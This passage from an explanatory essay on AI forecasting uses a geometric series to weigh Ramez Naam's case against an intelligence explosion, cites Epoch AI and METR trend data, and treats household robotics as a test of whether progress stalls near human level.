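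A simple series shows what his estimate means. Suppose that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large, which produces another, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The process keeps itself going only if r is at least 1. If r would have to be 5 to 10 times as large to reach 1, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the later rounds together add only 11 to 25 per cent to the original improvement. If r rose to 0.9, the total would be ten times the original improvement, so a forecast depends heavily on whether r is growing. Naam himself calls for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

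Epoch AI's figures are compatible with his view that acceleration is not growing. Epoch found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster later that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Since then the index has risen in a straight line, without speeding up further.

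None of this supports a ceiling at human level, and Naam doesn't claim that it does. He believes machines already have superhuman intelligence in some narrow areas, and he expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. His argument is about how quickly machines will improve once they help to build their successors. Machines could surpass people in every field through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion.

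### Robots

Robots are the clearest case of slow progress. They are still so far below people at household work that their results aren't evidence of what happens near the human level. Developers also have much less recorded movement than text for training, and each new attempt by a robot takes time and can break something.

Housework would be a good test of the experience argument, because a robot has to learn much of it by seeing, touching and trying. If robots improved quickly until they did housework about as well as people and then stopped improving, despite more practice, larger networks and better hands, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument. Robots are still too far behind people for anyone to know whether this will happen.
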